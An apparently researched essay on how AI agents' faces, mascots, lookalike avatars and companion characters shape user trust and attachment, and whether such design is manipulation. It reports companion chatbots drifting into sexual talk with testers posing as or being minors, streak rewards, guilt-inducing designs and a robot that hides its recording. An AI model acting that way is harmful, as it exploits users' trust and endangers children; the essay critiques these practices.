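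In their own experiment, which was closer to everyday life, they photographed students and, about a week later, had them play a game in which they could invest money with a series of partners. Some of the partners' faces were blends that were 40% the student's own face. Outside raters thought the students and these blends looked more closely related than real parents and children. The 58 students included in the analysis did not invest more with partners who resembled them, and they did not like those partners more or expect them to be more honest, but they did remember their faces better. Researchers had previously detected the effect of a smile with the same game.

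Resemblance therefore probably has little or no effect on trust when people have other information. Making an agent smile would increase users' trust more than resemblance would.

### A face generated for each user

DeBruine's and Bailenson's teams had to collect and blend photographs for their experiments. A company could use an image generator to make a new face for every user of its app, based on a profile picture or a guess about what that user likes. The company wouldn't need a theory of kinship, because it could try several faces and keep whichever got the most approvals.

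Personalised faces could affect users even when experiments show no average effect. Suppose half of an agent's users approve 54% of its requests when it has face A and 46% when it has face B, and the other half do the reverse. An ordinary experiment would show 50% approval for both faces, so appearance would seem not to matter. If the company could show each user the face that makes them approve more requests, approval would rise to 54%.

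Finding out who responds to which face is the hard part of personalisation. A company would need about 600 decisions with each face to detect a gap of that size reliably from one user's choices alone. Grouping users by age, gender or country and assuming that members of a group react alike would be much quicker. Personalisation would then bring back the stereotypes, and they would be harder to notice because each user, including any journalist or regulator who opened the app, would see only the face chosen for them.

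Muse already adapts its looks to individual users to some extent, as it did with Victoria Song's cat-shaped loaf. But she could recognise the loaf as a joke, and it didn't suggest kinship. Accounts of Muse and Dots describe characters that users can change or choose, not faces blended from users' photographs or selected to get more permissions. The research system in *Future You* (2025) goes further by generating a digital twin of each user, meant to strengthen the user's connection to their future self. A study cited in *Future You* linked emotional trust in lookalike AI avatars to how uncanny people found them, so a close copy may put off users who wouldn't notice a faint resemblance.

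### The likeness of a relative

In April 2026 a video of an elderly Chinese woman talking to a likeness of her dead son spread across Chinese social media. A related hashtag drew more than 90 million views, according to The Star's *Grief meets AI with lifelike avatars* (2026). Yan, in *China family creates AI clone to comfort elderly mum*, describes the son as an AI creation that could chat with his mother, which makes it sound like an AI agent with the dead man's face.

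The fullest account, from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026), is different. The woman was 80 and had a heart condition, and her family hid from her that her only son had died in a car accident. They hired Zhang Zewei, the founder of a company called Super Brain, who played the son himself, using software that replaced his face and voice with the dead man's. Zhang first posted the video in July 2023. Walsh (2023) supports this version, reporting that Super Brain's clients could hold video calls with an employee who appeared with a lost person's face and voice. *China man uses deepfake technology to disguise himself as late father* (Lu) describes a similar deception, in which a man posed as his father to his frail 91-year-old grandmother.

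The case is therefore evidence about a likeness, not about an AI agent. It does suggest how much trust a likeness can gain. The woman told the caller that she missed him and asked when he would come home. A stranger in a white coat might gain some trust in his medical knowledge, but this woman believed she was talking to her son, whom she had trusted all his life. Zhang described the calls as a "well-intentioned lie", but a swindler could use the same face to ask for money. The details call for some caution because they come largely from Zhang, who sells this service and says the woman has since died.

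City News Service's *In China, AI brings the dead back, raises questions for the living* reports that Super Brain has made avatars for more than 1,000 bereaved families since 2023, and that its interactive systems generate their own replies. Many clients know they are talking to an avatar. Zhang Xinyu, who had an avatar made of her late father, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Star, that the comfort may be simulated but "the love behind it is real". Nobody has deceived her about whether her father is alive, whereas that deception is the main wrong in the other case.

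People who know a likeness is artificial can still misjudge what it says. *和已故的人“再说一次话* (科技小蘑菇, 2026) describes a University of Colorado Boulder study in which 16 bereaved people talked to AI versions of someone they had lost. Most of them overlooked invented details as long as the tone was right, but one uncharacteristic word could make the likeness unconvincing. Tone is a poor test of accuracy, which may not matter when a simulated grandmother misremembers a holiday but would if she recommended an investment. The likeness in that study seems to have come from wording, so a text-only agent could have the same effect.

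A company that runs an AI likeness of a person can also withdraw it. 澎湃新闻's *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026) describes people who lost AI versions of dead relatives after China introduced new rules. One woman avoided talking to her AI "grandfather" the day before it went offline.

### Matching as courtesy

Clinics often like to employ staff who share their patients' language and background, and few people object. Matching an avatar to its audience could be a similar courtesy. If the advice is sound, a face that makes patients readier to accept it could improve their health. There is some evidence that matching increases trust. The Japanese participants who preferred the Asian woman said that people like themselves felt familiar and trustworthy, and Ashrafi and colleagues cite a study in which people tended to trust avatars of their own gender and age range.

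But matching people's looks is a less dependable way to earn trust than this suggests. Ozono and colleagues found that German, Egyptian and Russian participants ranked avatars of other ethnicities first. Matching had no detectable effect on trust in the job interviews. A nurse from a patient's own community also offers more than a familiar appearance. She may speak the patient's first language, know what the family eats and have a reputation among the neighbours to protect. Developers can give an avatar the language and the knowledge of local food, and both would help even if it had no face, but they can't make it a neighbour with a reputation to protect.

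The job interviews provide a better argument for matching, because rejected applicants suspected ethnic bias less when the interviewer shared their race. A matched face spares people a false suspicion if the software is fair, but it also makes people harmed by biased software less likely to complain. An employer should therefore check the software's decisions for bias before it considers the interviewer's skin colour.

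Letting users choose the avatar is more courteous than secretly choosing for them, and it avoids guessing their preferences from their ethnicity. But most of Ashrafi and colleagues' participants picked a doctor when given a free choice, and an app that offered a doctor avatar would still need to tell users whether a doctor was involved in the advice.

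## Companion characters, emotional attachment and children

The effect of a first impression of an AI agent should fade as its user sees more of its work, as the effect of faces did in the trust games. Attachment can instead grow with use. Psychologists use "attachment" to mean a bond in which people seek someone's company, turn to them for comfort and feel distress when they are apart. Someone attached to an AI character may judge its abilities quite accurately and still find it hard to refuse its requests or delete it, because that would feel like hurting or losing a friend.

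Attachment is therefore a second way that appearance can change what users do. If an app offers a $10 upgrade, a new user considers whether it is worth the price, but a user who has talked to the same character every night for three months may also consider how the character will react if they decline. Experiments in which people meet an agent for ten minutes can't detect this effect.

Attachment doesn't always develop, though. In *Can We Be Friends with Mitsuku?*, Croes and Antheunis (2021) had 118 people chat with the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Liking, intimacy and other signs of friendship fell. Mitsuku relied mainly on prewritten rules and soon became predictable, which is less true of characters built on large language models. Some companies also now use more than conversation to bring people back.

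### How Ani rewards its users

A companion character is an AI persona offered for friendship, romance or emotional support. Elon Musk's company xAI added two to its chatbot, Grok, in July 2025. One of them, Ani, has an animated body and speaks aloud. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend*, describes it as a blonde, 22-year-old anime character that can strip to its underwear on command. The other is a red panda that insults people.

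Ani rewards users both during a conversation and over longer periods. An "affection system" responds to what the user says, and Ani may blush or send a heart. *Grok and @grok on X*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families, describes rewards that take longer to earn. Users raise their relationship level by spending time with a companion and doing things it "likes", and they unlock special clothing by keeping up a streak. The app also sends notifications inviting users to resume conversations, including sexual ones.

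Common Sense Media links Ani's clothing to streaks, while Desmarais links a lingerie outfit to an explicit mode that the user switches on. In both accounts, Ani's appearance changes in return for something the user does. It isn't clear that a higher affection score unlocks outfits, although people often assume it does.

A new outfit is a reward for days of use, whereas users see Jolly's rosy cheeks before they have done anything. People tend to repeat behaviour that is rewarded. A streak also gives users something to lose. Someone who has talked to Ani for 40 days running may open the app on the 41st mainly to protect the streak, which only counts days of use and doesn't measure whether the conversations did them any good.

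A company could use the same technique with a companion that has no body. Duolingo, a language-learning app, rewards daily streaks, and a text-only companion could unlock pet names or new stories. The body matters because it provides a reward that many users want and can see at once, and that costs the company very little.

### Objections to Ani and xAI's limits

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that Grok's companion mode tries to amplify the worst existing problems with emotional dependence. Barak acknowledged that he works for a competitor, but the description of the rewards supports his criticism, which would apply regardless of how Ani was dressed.

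The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US campaign group, objected to the sexual content. Desmarais reports that, after minimal testing, an NCOSE employee got Ani to describe itself as a child and make sexual remarks, even before turning on the explicit mode. Ani's official age of 22 evidently did not prevent this. Common Sense Media's testers also found companions that acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends. Most of this behaviour is verbal, so changing Ani's appearance would not stop it.

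Desmarais's source for the limits was Grok's own output, according to which the explicit mode required age authentication and parental controls restricted mature content. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence that they exist. xAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and require parental permission for users under 18. But in Common Sense Media's testing, which ran to January 2026, the website did not ask for an age and the app accepted any birth date. Ani was still available and popular, though only paying users had full access to the companions.

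Teenagers who gave their real age got one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, it began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and with sexual content. xAI also uses a red panda for Bad Rudi, a foul-mouthed character in the adult version of the app. A parent could therefore have learned almost nothing from Good Rudi's appearance about what it might say later in a conversation.

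### What a body adds to words and a voice

People can become attached to software that has no body. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that had no face. Some users grieved for it as they would for a friend, and within days the company brought it back for subscribers.

The companion app Replika is a more telling case because its characters do have bodies. In February 2023 its maker blocked erotic conversation but left the avatars unchanged. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that users felt their companion had become someone else, and many mourned it. If attachment had depended mainly on the avatar, an update that didn't change it should have caused less grief. But users had also lost a feature they valued, and some would have been upset however their companion looked.

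*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a larger experiment, in which Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it in every version. However, they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. No version had an animated body, so the experiment can't show what Ani's body adds.

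A trial in Australian care homes came closer to separating the effect of a robot's body from the effect of its behaviour. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) studied 415 residents with dementia. Some spent time with PARO, a furry robot seal that moves and responds to touch. Others had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest had their usual care. Residents talked to and looked at the working seal more than the inactive one, but both seals made residents' expressions less blank than usual care did. The furry body seems to have had some effect by itself, and its responses added to that effect. Ani's users can't stroke it, and few of them have dementia, so the result may not apply to a figure on a phone.

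The evidence therefore can't show how much of the attachment to Ani comes from its body. An experiment could test this by keeping the words, voice and relationship levels the same while showing users an animated figure, a still picture or no image. It would have to run for months and record whether people cancelled when reminded that they could. For now, the reactions to Replika and GPT-4o suggest that attachment comes mostly from conversation. Appearance may matter more as a reward companies can offer people for staying.

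Meta and OpenAI don't sell Muse and Dots as romantic partners, and nothing in the accounts of either product resembles Ani's affection system. But users can name and dress the agents, which stay with them for months. Justin Joseph, the public relations professor, told Sataua that users "may treat it less like software and more like a companion or assistant". Attachment might make it hard for an Ani user to cancel a subscription. It might also make it hard for a Muse user to disconnect an inbox, which could do much more harm if the agent proved unreliable.

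### Agents for adults that look like toys

Meta presents Muse as a productivity assistant for people aged 18 and over. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* likens it to a customisable toy and reports that campaigners see severe risks for children and teenagers. They are also concerned about the Muse Charm, a device for carrying the agent around, which Meta has announced but not yet given a release date. *Meta debuts Tamagotchi-style "charm" housing an AI agent* (Hahn, 2026) compares the device to 1990s virtual pets, which owners had to keep feeding. *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid* (Wright, 2026) likens the name and look of OpenAI's characters, which include a frog and a heart, to gummy sweets.

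On 30 September 2026, the day after OpenAI launched Dots, Josh Golin, executive director of the US children's advocacy group Fairplay, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate whether Meta and OpenAI were "deliberately trying to get kids hooked on AI agents", according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*.

Golin had made a similar argument the previous December, when Disney let OpenAI's video app Sora use more than 200 of its characters. Fairplay's *Disney Betrays Kids with OpenAI Deal, Child Advocacy Group Says* (2025) quotes his complaint that OpenAI claimed to prohibit children from using Sora while luring them with their favourite characters. His argument was stronger in that case because millions of children already loved Mickey Mouse, whereas Jolly was unknown before September.

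There is little public evidence that either company meant to attract children. OpenAI told Sataua that its designers drew partly on Codex Pets, an earlier feature of its coding tool, whose users are mostly programmers. Il Post points out that Labubu dolls, which Jolly resembles, have sold well to adults as well as children. Meta's chief AI officer posted some Jolly memes that Dellinger called "entirely too horny", which suggests they were not meant to appeal to young children.

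A character can reach children whatever its designers intended. In *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years*, Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues (1991) asked 229 children to match logos with products. Among the six-year-olds, 91% matched Old Joe, the cartoon camel in Camel cigarette advertisements, with a picture of a cigarette. About as many matched Mickey Mouse with the Disney Channel. The study showed that the children knew which product Old Joe advertised, but it did not show that they wanted cigarettes.

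Children may also find Muse easier to get than Dots. When Il Post compared them in October, Muse was free and worked through WhatsApp as well as its own app. Dots required a paid ChatGPT plan, so a child who liked the look of a dot would probably have needed an adult's payment card.

### Attracting children and misleading them

Critics of toy-like agents tend to describe two problems at once, attracting children and misleading them, although these have different remedies. A garden swimming pool attracts children without misleading them about what it is, while a brightly coloured detergent capsule does both because it looks like a sweet.

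If Jolly's look only attracts children, an age check that worked would solve the problem. But a misleading look does harm once a child is using the agent. A child who takes the agent for a toy may tell it secrets without realising that a company can store them. The look may also mislead parents, who decide what their children can use but often have time only to glance at the screen.

This is more serious because Muse will engage in sexual roleplay. Cole (2026), in *No One Is Like This*, reports that Muse sexted with a user, Vanniall, while playing real people. She wanted to see whether it would stop a fan scenario that pushed boundaries, and found that it encouraged her. Adults may want this, but the character's fur and rosy cheeks give parents no reason to expect it.

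Toys with built-in chatbots raise a different problem because they are children's products and look like it, and Fairplay objects to what they do. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) describes an advisory in which Fairplay argued that AI toys prey on children's trust and disrupt their relationships with people. A year later, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop* (Verghese, 2026) announced a letter from more than 150 groups and experts asking both retailers to stop selling the toys. On 4 December, *Breaking News* (Verghese, 2026) reported that eBay had agreed to remove AI toys for children. The decision doesn't affect Muse, and making Muse look more adult wouldn't address the concerns about AI toys.

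### How children judge characters

Animated characters can change how children judge things unrelated to the character. In *Influence of Licensed Characters on Children's Taste and Snack Preferences*, Roberto, Baik and colleagues (2010) gave 40 children aged four to six pairs of identical snacks, with a cartoon character such as Shrek on one of the two packets. The children tended to say that the snack with the character tasted better, although the effect was weaker for carrots than for sweeter food. The children already knew and liked these characters, so an unfamiliar one might have less influence.

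Children also seem more likely than adults to repeat a robot's mistakes. In *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues asked people which of several lines matched another in length, while a group of small humanoid robots sometimes gave the same wrong answer aloud. Children aged seven to nine got 87% right on their own and 75% with the robots present, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults mostly ignored the robots. Unlike the studies of adults and avatars, this experiment included bad advice. But it did not compare the robots with a faceless device, so the children may have been responding to the voices or the group's unanimity rather than to how the robots looked.

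Evidence about AI products made for children is thinner. Spichak (2026) reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that almost no research exists on how AI toys affect young children's neurodevelopment, although companies have sold millions of them. One small study found that the toys handled pretend play poorly. A toy that can't play along might bore a child before any attachment forms, or leave a child who sees it as a friend confused about why it won't join in.

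The concern about appearance is still better founded for children than for adults, because there is direct evidence that a cartoon can change what a child thinks of a cracker. But the most serious allegations about chatbots and children concern what the chatbots say. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies about sexual conversations with children. The Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) describes revelations that Meta had approved sexualised roleplay between chatbots and children as young as eight. Mills treats Fairplay's complaint as the same theory of harm that later appeared in state lawsuits against OpenAI. Those lawsuits, however, accuse ChatGPT of encouraging suicide and giving dangerous medical advice, which a chatbot can do without a mascot.

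### The case for companions

Many people use companion characters because they are lonely, and there is reasonable evidence that the characters help, at least for a while. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a week-long study, participants also felt less lonely after each day's conversation. The best explanation was that the companion made them feel heard. A week is too short to show whether people who use companions this way see their friends less over the following months.

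Talking to software can also be practice for talking to people. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* (Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot called Noora with 30 autistic people. Noora presented everyday situations and gave feedback on their replies. After four weeks, most of those who practised with it responded with more empathy, including when they talked to a person. Noora was a training program, though, and a companion that always sounds delighted would teach its users much less about how people react.

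The care-home trial suggests that a friendly body can be part of the benefit for isolated older people. A resident who would never type into a text box may happily talk to a robot seal. Replacing the seal with a grey square because its fur reveals nothing about its software would not improve that resident's life.

None of these benefits requires a streak. If xAI let users choose any of Ani's outfits on the first day, those who enjoy talking to it could still have the same conversations. Users would have one less reason to return when they didn't otherwise want to. A ban on virtual partners for minors would protect teenagers from this pressure to return, but not lonely adults, who may find it just as hard to resist.

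## When an agent's appearance counts as manipulation

Ani's outfits, Jolly's rosy cheeks and a chatbot's lab coat can influence people without giving them a good reason to do anything. The fourth premise of the argument for concern is that such influence is either harmful enough to be a safety matter or manipulative because of how it works. Whether an agent's appearance is manipulative depends on the definition of manipulation, and philosophers have several competing ones.

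### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudges

Suppose a company wants users to connect their calendars to its AI agent. It could explain that the agent would then spot clashing meetings, or it could offer a free month to anyone who connects. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, count both as persuasion, because users get an open argument or incentive that they can weigh for themselves. Coercion leaves people no acceptable alternative, as when a company threatens to delete all of a user's files. Deception causes a false belief, for example that the calendar will never leave the user's phone. A nudge, such as putting the calendar at the top of a list of services, changes how a choice looks without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost.

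People who give in to persuasion or coercion can usually explain why they did. According to Susser and colleagues, manipulation interferes with how someone decides, so the person may not fully understand why they acted. They regard nearly all deception as manipulation, but point out that people can also manipulate others with true statements. For example, someone losing an argument with their partner might casually mention something the partner still feels guilty about.

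A mascot beside an approval button fits the definition of a nudge, but calling it one doesn't answer the critics, because some nudges are manipulative and others aren't. A nutrition label also fits the definition, and it just helps shoppers decide.

### Competing definitions of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It usually exploits a weakness, and it is more worrying when it targets a particular person's weaknesses, but it only has to be hidden to count. In their example, someone loves martinis but knows they shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person aren't manipulating them, because the temptation is open. Other friends who post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing the person will see them and stay sober, are manipulating them, even though this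 leads to the better decision.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from the setting the manipulator thinks is ideal. The same emotional appeal can therefore be manipulative or innocent, depending on what the speaker believes. A person who describes starving children in vivid detail isn't manipulating the listener if they sincerely think the children's suffering deserves that much attention. Noggle does not require the influence to be hidden, since people can know that someone is playing on their emotions and still give in.

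Manipulation is also commonly thought to bypass reason, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. A strict definition would cover only influence that produces behaviour with no input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, and so would exclude nagging and guilt trips. A loose definition would cover any influence that isn't rational, including dressing up for a job interview. Almost no AI agent's face would count as manipulative under the strict definition, because users can still think before they press a button, while nearly every face that had any effect would count under the loose one.

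The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this problem. In his account, which the encyclopedia summarises, people manipulate someone when they influence that person without caring whether their method reveals any reason to comply. This carelessness account fits companies well because it doesn't require them to hide anything or to believe that their users are making a mistake.

### Faces that mislead people about the machine

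*Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) examines how home robots could harm people's privacy. In one of its examples, as Danaher retells it in *Robot Betrayal*, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. People may relax when the robot looks away, because a person who looked away would stop seeing them.

Critics use the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" for the use of humanlike features to mislead people about what a machine is or does. Leong and Selinger (2019) classified its main types and the harms they can cause in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*. According to Danaher, they worry that people respond automatically to a robot's humanlike features and then assume it has human limits, when it might, for instance, see in infrared.

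Danaher thinks critics have confused different kinds of deception, and separates three:

- **External state deception** is about the world outside the machine. A medical robot might exaggerate an illness to sell treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the machine has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as affection for its owner.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or state that the machine does have, such as a working camera.

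Affection is the most disputed case. Danaher argues that a robot that acts affectionately usually isn't deceiving anyone. People judge a friend's affection by behaviour because they can't see into the friend's mind, and Danaher would accept the same evidence from a robot. But the behaviour has to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, and a robot that is affectionate one day and works against its owner the next may be a false friend. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling". Coggins (2025) argues that robots can't be friends because friends must communicate honestly about themselves.

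Even if Danaher is right about robots, the argument does little to justify giving an AI agent an illustrated face. A company can give an avatar any expression it likes, so a smile shown to every user is weak evidence of how the agent will treat them.

Danaher judges hidden capacities much more harshly. When a company sells a robot as a companion and the robot builds a shared history with its owner, Danaher thinks the owner is entitled to loyalty, so the robot betrays the owner if it secretly records them for someone else. He suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, as Roxane might have asked about the love letters Cyrano de Bergerac wrote for another man.

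Agents on a screen could mislead people in the same way as the robot with averted eyes. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app. If its mascot curled up and went to sleep at that moment, users could reasonably conclude that the agent had stopped reading their email. (This example is invented, and no account of Jolly describes it.) A grey square that dimmed would mislead people in much the same way, so the animation would be deceptive however plain the mascot was.

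### Six faces and three verdicts

The table applies three of the definitions to six faces. In the lab coat example, the company knows that no doctor has checked the chatbot's answers and expects users to think one has. In the last example, the company does not tell users about the resemblance and does not think a resemblance is a good reason to trust an agent.

| Face | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading people astray (Noggle) | Carelessness (Klenk) |
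|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoon the user chose from a menu | No | No | No |
| A default mascot on an agent that makes payments | Only if the company hides its purpose | Only if the company thinks the agent doesn't deserve the trust it gains | Yes, if the mascot is there to win trust and nobody considered whether the agent deserved it |
| A lab coat on a health chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sad face when the user tries to cancel | No | Yes | Yes |
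| A face that won the most permissions in tests | Probably | Only if the company thinks some of those permissions are mistakes | Yes |
| A face generated to resemble the user | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions agree that the chosen cartoon isn't manipulative, because the user knows it is decoration and the company isn't using it to obtain anything. That could change if the company removed from the menu every character that made people refuse more requests. Choosing a frog from the rest would then be much like being given a face that had performed best in a test.

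They also agree about the lab coat, though everyone can see it. Susser and colleagues describe a manager who threatens her staff with a realistic fake gun. The staff know she is influencing them but misunderstand how, as do users who take the coat as a sign that a doctor is responsible for the advice. Danaher's defence of superficial signals wouldn't help this company either. A chatbot could show through its answers that it knows a lot of medicine, but its behaviour could not show that a doctor had checked them.

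The definitions disagree most about the sad face. Susser and colleagues deny that an open guilt trip is manipulation. They see it as coercion if the person can't resist it, and otherwise the person is simply acting on a bad reason. On Noggle's account, it is manipulation. In one of his examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks because it is Gretel's turn and he wants Chinese food. He tells her nothing false or new, but he plays on her sympathy so that she gives his wishes more weight than they deserve. A drooping mascot plays on a user's sympathy in the same way when the user should be thinking about whether the subscription is worth its price.

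Noggle's verdict is more convincing, because it would be odd to call a drawing coercive when the user can dismiss it with one click. If the user does give in, "acting on a bad reason" describes what is wrong with the design, because the company supplied that reason on purpose. Danaher's test also counts against the sad face, because a mascot that looks hurt only on the cancellation page isn't behaving consistently like something with feelings.

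Even Susser and colleagues would object to some versions of the sad face. They discuss Uber's messages urging drivers to keep working, such as one telling a driver that they were $10 short of an arbitrary earnings figure. They conclude that the messages weren't manipulative because drivers could see what Uber was doing and the messages weren't closely targeted. But they would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages for when a driver's bills were due. A sad face shown only to users a company had identified as lonely would be manipulative for the same reason.

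In the test example, the definitions differ on which state of mind makes the company manipulative. Suppose a team tries 20 faces and keeps the one that gets the most approvals, sincerely believing that the agent helps people and that every approval is therefore good for them. Noggle would not call this manipulation, just as he doesn't think a sincere advertiser manipulates customers. Under Klenk's definition, it is manipulation because the team counted approvals without considering whether users had good reason to give them. Susser and colleagues would probably call it manipulation too, since most users would assume the face was decoration or branding. But they require the company to intend the influence to be hidden, so they might not apply the term to a company that told users how it had chosen the face.

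The face that resembles the user fits Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation best, because the resemblance is hidden, aimed at one person and meant to exploit a tendency that person may not know about. A user who asks for an avatar that looks like them could get an identical picture, but they would know about the resemblance and could take it into account.

### Visible faces and hidden purposes

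A defender of mascots could object that if manipulation is hidden influence, a large cartoon character in the middle of a screen can't be manipulative, because users can plainly see it.

People can see a face without knowing why it is there. Susser and colleagues illustrate this with the graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers don't need to understand the psychology of disgust to see that a health authority is trying to put them off smoking. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that people would drink instead of smoke, smokers would see the same pictures without knowing their purpose, and would rightly feel manipulated if they found out.

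A company could test its design by imagining a caption under the mascot that reads, "We use this character because people who see it approve more payments." If the mascot would stop working once users had read the caption, its influence depends on their ignorance. The encyclopedia attributes a similar view to Alan Strudler, who thinks an influence is manipulative if it works only because its target doesn't know how it works.

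The objection does succeed for many ordinary mascots. Most adults know that companies use likeable characters to sell things, so a mascot that does only that has no hidden purpose. But an influence can also pass the caption test and still be manipulative on Noggle's definition, because some influences work even when they are disclosed. People might read "This character looks sad so that you will stay" and still feel a little guilty about cancelling.

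### No design is neutral

Defenders of nudges often argue that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation's risks somehow, and patients are more likely to agree to it if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. An agent also has to look like something, and even a blank text box may affect users' judgement, since some people seem to regard a machine-like interface as objective.

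A company that chooses an agent's face because it gets users to approve payments is responsible for that choice, even though it can't avoid influencing them in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which Jones is riding a packed subway to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

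The argument does show that influence alone isn't manipulation. If it were, every design would be manipulative and the word would be useless for choosing between them. Whether a design is manipulative depends on how the company chose it. A surgeon can give a patient both the survival rate and the death rate, but a company can't show users every face the agent might have had. Users therefore depend more on the company to choose for a good reason, such as making two agents easy to tell apart.

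### Companies that meant no harm

Employees who approve a mascot may just have liked the drawing and never thought about permissions. Noggle agrees with Susser and colleagues that manipulation requires some intention, and there is a good case for this. Noggle compares manipulation to lying. A person who sincerely says something false hasn't lied, and he thinks a person who sincerely points others in the wrong direction hasn't manipulated them. He also argues that it makes little sense to forbid something that people can't tell they are doing.

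Other philosophers don't require conscious intent to manipulate. According to the encyclopedia, Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate by recklessly trying to get their way, even if they don't realise they are doing so. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously mean to make them feel guilty, but Manne still regards the presents as manipulative.

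Recklessness is a better standard for companies than conscious intention. Noggle's worry about forbidding what people can't detect is much weaker when a company can run an experiment and look at the results. Suppose a company learns that an agent's face makes users approve more bad requests, and keeps the face because total approvals went up. Whatever its designers meant at first, the company now knows it is benefiting from its users' mistakes. Noggle also raises the difficulty of reading a stranger's mind, which is smaller for a business because it may have written down what its experiment was supposed to increase.

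Intention is harder to identify when software selects an agent's face. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests versions of an interface and keeps whichever ones increase some behaviour, such as buying a product. The result might be a guilt trip that nobody at the company designed or even noticed. Some philosophers would say that the algorithm manipulates people in a looser sense, and others would call its influence only "manipulation-like". A third view attributes the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. This view is the most practical for AI agents because it identifies people who could have acted differently.

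Muse's agents already make some choices about their appearance. Victoria Song's agent turned its avatar into a cat-shaped loaf, and presumably nobody at Meta had picked that picture for her. The loaf was a joke if the agent was only trying to amuse her, but it would be careless manipulation if Meta had trained its agents to choose whatever got people to share more, even if no employee had imagined the loaf.

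### Users who like the mascot

Many people enjoy these characters, and telling them they are victims can seem patronising. They also have a philosophical argument on their side. Sarah Buss thinks that manipulation is often harmless and even valuable, and that romance may depend on it. Shlomo Cohen counts much everyday tact as manipulation, including putting an insecure person at ease, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad.

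But a user who loves Jolly's fur may object strongly on learning that it made them less careful with their bank account. Susser and colleagues also argue that people care about making their own choices as well as getting good results. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who would rather choose his own furniture even if a decorator could do it better. By the same reasoning, someone could be glad they connected their calendar and still resent how a company got them to do it.

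The objection is strongest when users know how an agent's face affects them. Suppose a man has put off his tax return because it frightens him, and he chooses a cheerful cartoon face for his agent, knowing it will make him less anxious. He understands the influence and uses it for his own purposes, so none of the definitions gives a good reason to call it manipulation. The company could lose this defence if it used the same cartoon to get him to buy insurance he didn't need.

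### Unsafe faces and manipulative faces

The man with the tax return could still make an expensive mistake if feeling calmer led him to let the agent submit a form he hasn't read. In the earlier invented example, a friendly face led users to approve more bad requests, and the harm would be the same if each user had chosen the face. A company that discovered this would have a safety problem to fix, even though it hadn't manipulated anyone.

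A company can also act manipulatively without causing any measurable harm. Suppose it secretly gives every user an avatar that looks slightly like them, but users don't grant the agent any more permissions. That result is quite likely, because the evidence that resemblance increases trust is weak. Susser and colleagues would say that nobody had been manipulated, because manipulation, like deception, has to succeed. But they would call what the company did a "manipulative practice", a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They judge such practices by whether someone tried to conceal an influence, exploit a weakness and target individuals, so a critic wouldn't have to find a user whose mind the avatar had changed.

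Sometimes an agent's appearance influences a user without doing material harm. A face that won the most permissions in tests might persuade someone to connect their calendar, and the agent might then save them an hour a week. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser and colleagues, 2019) describes the deeper harm of manipulation as a loss of autonomy, people's ability to make their own choices for their own reasons, rather than a loss of money. Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulated people still make a choice. The user in this example did choose to connect their calendar, but partly because of a test result they didn't know about, which had nothing to do with their calendar. That seems wrong, though the wrong is small when only a calendar is at stake.

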